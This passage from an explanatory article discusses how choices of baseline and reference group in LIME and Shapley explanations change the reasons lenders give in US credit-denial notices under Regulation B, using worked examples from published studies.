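**4. The user can tune the remaining settings on other cases.** Some settings, such as LIME's kernel width, have no obvious link to the question, so the user can choose them on held-out records similar to the case. The score used at this stage should reflect the question, not stability. If the doctor wants to know how the risk would respond to realistic changes in treatment, the user can make such changes to the held-out records and measure how well LIME's slopes predict the change in output. Using the same changes for every kernel width avoids OptiLIME's problem of measuring fit over a neighbourhood that changes with the kernel width. The user can then test the settings on planted shortcuts and on simple models with known coefficients, and reject those that fail badly.

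**5. Analysts should choose every setting before they see the explanation.** Otherwise, they can keep changing settings until the result looks right. If a feature ranks first under 30% of the settings an analyst might defend, an analyst who tries five of them at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one that ranks it first. A dated record of the choices, including the software version and seeds, lets others check that the settings were chosen beforehand.

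**6. The user reports what is still open.** They run every alternative on the list and report which conclusions hold under all of them. Where the alternatives disagree, they give the range and the reason. Averaging the alternatives into a single list would hide the disagreement and might not answer anyone's question.

### When several settings remain

Context seldom singles out one setting, and Shanklin and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about their own case study. A question such as "why is this patient at higher risk than others on the ward?" rules out a baseline of zeros but leaves dozens of possible background datasets.

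The procedure can leave several settings, however, as long as they agree on whatever the reader will use. In the credit example with two kinds of reference applicant, credit use had the larger attribution whenever more than 62.5% of the reference applicants were at (0.3, 0.5). If that share is between 70% and 90% in all reasonable reference groups, the attribution of credit use lies between 2.04 and 2.28, and that of debt between 1.62 and 1.86. Credit use then ranks first in every group, even though no single group has been chosen. If the reasonable range is 50% to 80% instead, the order is undetermined, and an honest report would state this.

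Sometimes the explanations from different settings will agree on very little, and a ranked list of reasons would make the explanation seem more certain than it is. The user could instead ask a narrower question, such as how this patient differs from another particular patient, or test directly how the output responds to a specific change.

Deciding who writes the list of alternatives is a harder problem. Fixing the choices in advance stops an analyst from picking settings to get a preferred explanation of one case, but an organisation can still choose a convenient rule for all its cases. If the baseline has the most common postcode, postcode gets an attribution of zero for everyone who lives there, even if the model relies on it heavily. The hospital or lender can follow every step above and still do this. The people who receive the explanations, or an auditor acting for them, need to be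 able to see the list and add to it.

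## Credit denials and the choice of comparison group

In US lending, a regulator has already listed some reasonable comparisons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. Since Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that turns someone down must also send an adverse action notice that gives its principal reasons or tells the applicant that they have a right to them. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 and published its own version in the Federal Register as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

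### What the notice has to contain

Lenders have a strong incentive to follow the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, because doing so in good faith protects them from civil liability under the Act. Its main rules on reasons are these:

- The reasons have to be accurate, and they have to concern factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".
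- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit risk. The CFPB's example is the age of a car.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

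If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender only has to name the bankruptcy and needs no comparison group. But when a scoring system is used, the lender has to decide which of many factors were the principal ones. The CFPB doesn't prescribe a method, but it gives two examples. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or those furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to either.

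This text was still in force in late 2026. The latest amendments took effect on July 21, 2026 and made three changes, none of them to the rules on notices, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a note by the law firm Cooley. In 2023, the CFPB issued guidance on AI that told lenders with complex models that in many cases they couldn't just pick reasons from its sample checklist, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reported. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and the commentary, which still apply.

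### Two accepted comparisons

An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 175 shows how the CFPB's two methods can disagree. The applicant scores 130.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | **30** |
| Credit use | 25 | 45 | **20** | 50 | **25** |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 42 | **12** | 46 | 16 |
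| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 53 | 18 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it lists credit use and recent inquiries under the first comparison, and payment history and credit use under the second. Because scorecard points add up, each factor's shortfall equals its interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed when the comparison group is the background dataset. These values have no sampling error, and both notices follow a method that the CFPB accepts.

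This makes the rule against leaving out a principal reason weaker than it looks. Payment history is the main reason under one method and the third under the other, so whether it is a "principal" reason depends on the lender's choice of group. The commentary also leaves open two smaller choices: what counts as "slightly above", and whether the lender calculates the averages while developing the system or while using it. The averages may differ if the mix of applicants has changed in between.

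### A bank's procedure for complex models

A neural network doesn't award points factor by factor, so the lender needs another way to divide up the shortfall. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed baseline Shapley values for this purpose. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

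1. The model predicts the applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan if the prediction is above a threshold.
2. The lender picks a reference point $x^A$, a record that the model would approve.
3. With the reference as the baseline and the refused applicant's record $x^D$ as the input, the program divides the difference in log-odds, $f(x^D) - f(x^A)$, among the features by their Shapley values.
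4. The features with the largest shares become the candidate reasons.

Nair and colleagues write that any reference point will work for their method. The arithmetic does work with any reference point, but the reasons given for a denial can change with the choice. Lenders commonly use a profile with very favourable values, though Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest point on the decision boundary, which shows the applicant the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. However, the boundary is itself an estimate, and each applicant gets a different reference point, which may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the nearest boundary point that differs from the applicant's profile only in features the applicant can easily change.

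The worked example uses simulated credit card data and sets the reference at the 75th percentile of every feature. The threshold for refusal is a 25% default risk. The model predicts a risk of 1.6% for the reference and 29.4% for one refused applicant. The method attributes 59.5% of the difference between these two risks to the age of the applicant's oldest credit account and 31.2% to the number of credit inquiries in the past year.

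On the log-odds scale, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold. About 93% of the difference therefore separates an excellent applicant from a barely acceptable one, and the remaining 7% is the margin by which this applicant failed. The explanation is a sound account of why the applicant is not excellent, but the applicant probably wants to know why they didn't pass.

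The reference may also not resemble any real person, because its percentiles are taken separately for each column. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) instead proposes grouping the records on the other side of the decision into clusters and putting one reference at the centre of each. An expert can check this short list before the program explains any decision, which avoids having to justify a new reference for every applicant. Each applicant still gets a reference that is fairly close.

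### Fields that have to move together

Baseline Shapley values require running the model on records that mix an applicant's values with a reference's, and some of these mixtures are impossible. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe a simulated applicant who owes \$16,229 on credit lines with a total limit of \$30,809, so utilization (balance divided by limit) is 53%. If only the utilization were replaced with a reference's 27%, it would no longer match the balance and limit, and the model's output would be hard to interpret. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace balance, limit and utilization together, as one block.

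Nair and colleagues group strongly correlated features for a similar reason, to avoid mixtures unlike anything in the training data. Their second refused applicant, who has a default risk of 85.8%, shows how grouping can change the notice:

| Feature | Share when treated separately | Share after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at least 30 days late in the past year | 31.3% | 75.7% for all three measures of lateness |
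| Amount past due | 28.9% | |
| Accounts late in the past six months | 16.6% | |
| Age of oldest account | 26.5% | 30.2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some other features counted in the applicant's favour. If the features are kept separate, a notice with two reasons would name late accounts and the amount past due, which measure the same problem. Grouping features would change the two reasons to lateness and the age of the oldest account. The age of the oldest account isn't in a group, but its share also rises because the program now runs the model on a different set of mixtures. For the same reason, a lender can't generally get a group's attribution by adding up the attributions of its features.

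When balance, limit and utilization are grouped, a large attribution for the group doesn't show which of the three the notice should name. Comparing the records can help. The applicant with 53% utilization owes about twice as much as one set of references with similar limits, which suggests naming utilization. But choosing that wording takes judgment beyond the Shapley calculation.

### Two groups of people who just passed

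Sudjianto, who was one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov tested how much the choice of reference group matters when everyone in it has almost the same score. They simulated credit records with six blocks, trained a boosted-tree model, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five simulations, they explained 400 refusals, comparing each with two reference groups of 50 people. Everyone in both groups had narrowly passed, with odds of default no more than 26% below those at the cut-off.

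The first group was a random sample of people from this narrow band of scores. The second contained the people in the band who most often landed in the same leaves of the model's trees as the refused applicant, so they tended to resemble the applicant in the features the model uses.

For the applicant with 53% utilization, the two groups gave these attributions, in log-odds:

| Block | Random group | Similar group |
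|---|---|---|
| Late payments | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit (balance, limit, utilization) | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Age of accounts | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Inquiries and new accounts | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant has an account that is at least 90 days late. In the random group, 54% of people had at least one late account, and average utilization was 53%, the same as the applicant's, so late payments account for most of the difference. Everyone in the similar group had a late account, so they must have had strengths elsewhere to pass. Their average utilization was 27%, and revolving credit becomes the leading reason. The same reversal appeared earlier with two baselines of equal score, but here the baselines are groups of plausible applicants.

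Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was especially large, but switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. Replacing the tree software with either of two other packages changed it for 3% to 6%. In this simulation, the choice of reference group mattered much more than the remaining errors in the model.

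Late payments ranked first in 57% of refusals with the random group and 51% with the similar group, while revolving credit ranked first in 26% and 33%. A lender that monitored only these percentages would see a modest shift and miss most of the changes in individual explanations, many of which cancel out.

Some of the 32% could be sampling noise. The random group was 50 people out of more than 2,000 in the band, and Sudjianto and Burakov do not report how often two random draws would have disagreed. Reruns on real credit data show that even 100 background records can be too few. A lender could avoid this sampling noise by using the whole band, which would take roughly 150,000 model runs per applicant with six blocks. The 32% comes from simulated data. The study also includes real home-equity loan records but does not compare the two groups on them. Sudjianto has two working manuscripts from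 September 2026 on choosing similar applicants as references, one for boosted trees and one for neural networks.

A different leading reason doesn't always change the notice, because a lender can name several reasons and the commentary doesn't require them to be in any particular order. In this case, however, the notice would change. If the lender names only factors that counted against the applicant, comparison with the random group gives late payments and age of accounts as the reasons. Comparison with the similar group gives revolving credit and late payments, with a negligible contribution from inquiries.

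"Age of accounts" would be a confusing reason to give this applicant, whose oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulation deliberately includes an unusual interaction in which a short credit history lowers the risk of people with high utilization, so the applicant compares badly with newer borrowers in the random group. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, and someone who read "length of credit history" would probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

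### What the law and the purpose of notices settle

Shanklin and colleagues examined which choices in the Wells Fargo procedure can be justified in the context of a credit denial. They found good support for a reference close to the pass mark. A denial notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first of the CFPB's two methods makes that comparison. Comparing applicants with that standard also helps them see where they fell short of qualifying better than comparing them with an excellent borrower does. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference close to the pass mark, though its worked example uses a much more favourable one.

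These are good arguments, but they don't fully settle the choice of comparison group. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so the law permits a reference group near the pass mark but doesn't require one. Both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups were near the pass mark, yet switching between them changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals, so a lender that follows the advice still has to decide which of the people who just passed to use.

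The commentary's first method uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and doesn't mention selecting those who most resemble the person refused. A lender that used only similar applicants might therefore have to argue that its results were "substantially similar" to those of an accepted method, which would be difficult if the leading reason often changed. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the CFPB's text doesn't specifically address Shapley values for groups of features, so the legal position is uncertain for both of their comparison groups.

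Shanklin and colleagues found no clear answer to how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments raise them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

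Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve the problem in this example but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would treat both factors as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of notices count against relying on Shapley shares without further argument, but they do not propose a replacement.

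### Matching the group to the purpose

The Senate committee behind the 1976 requirement had two main aims, according to a passage from its report quoted by the website Fintech Takes. It wanted to deter lenders from discriminating, which it expected to happen "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". It also wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit was deficient. Shanklin and colleagues divide the second aim into improving a later application and correcting errors. The best reference group differs for each of these uses.

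To help someone find an error, the notice should name any factor whose correction could reverse the decision. Suppose the late account in Sudjianto and Burakov's example was a credit bureau's mistake. By the simulation's risk formula, deleting it would lower the applicant's log-odds by about 2.6, more than the gap of 1.76, so the correction alone would probably have been enough for approval. Late payments get an attribution of 1.87 with the random group but only 0.61 with the similar group, because the program used the false entry to find "similar" people and chose 50 who also had late accounts. An error in the record can thus reduce its own attribution by influencing the choice of references, so a broad group of people who just passed is safer for this purpose.

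The similar group works better if the late account is genuine, because the applicant can't undo it but can pay off debt. By the same formula, cutting utilization from 53% to 10% of the existing limit would lower the log-odds by about 1.8, enough to close the gap. The explanation based on the random group doesn't show this, since that group's members used as much of their credit, on average, as the applicant did. The explanation based on the similar group ranks revolving credit first.

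But overall similarity is a crude way to choose the group. If the program matched the applicant with people who had equally high balances, it would hide the balance just as it hid the false late account. A better group would be people who passed despite sharing the features the applicant cannot soon change, such as past late payments and the age of the oldest account. Their balances and recent inquiries could differ from the applicant's, so the explanation would concentrate on those two features. This applies the idea behind Nair and colleagues' third option to a group of real people.

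Detecting discrimination requires comparing every applicant with the same broad group. A regulator can learn little from a single notice about how a lender treats different people, so it would have to compare many notices. If each applicant has a personal reference group, two people with identical late payments can get different reasons because the program compared them with different people. Comparing applicants with similar people can also hide a suspicious factor such as postcode, if those people all come from the applicant's own neighbourhood. Using all applicants as the reference group, the CFPB's second example, avoids both problems, though it is less useful to someone who wants to know why they narrowly missed approval.

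Notices name the factors that the lender scored, but they do not show whether a neutral-looking factor puts one group at a disadvantage. Regulation B used to address such cases through its "effects test", which dated from 1977. The 2026 amendments removed the test because the CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't cover such unequal effects, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The ban on deliberate discrimination remains, and notices must still give the real reasons for a decision.

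A lender could serve both purposes by running two comparisons, one with a broad group near the pass mark and one with people who share the features that the applicant can't change, and then naming the factors that matter in either. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, late payments and revolving credit would both appear, well within the suggested limit of four reasons. The lender would still need to check that the combined list met the CFPB's standard, and to drop or explain any reason the applicant would misread, such as "age of accounts". Whoever picks the reference group can influence which reasons applicants see, and the commentary's rules on selecting reasons don't require the lender to tell applicants which group it used.
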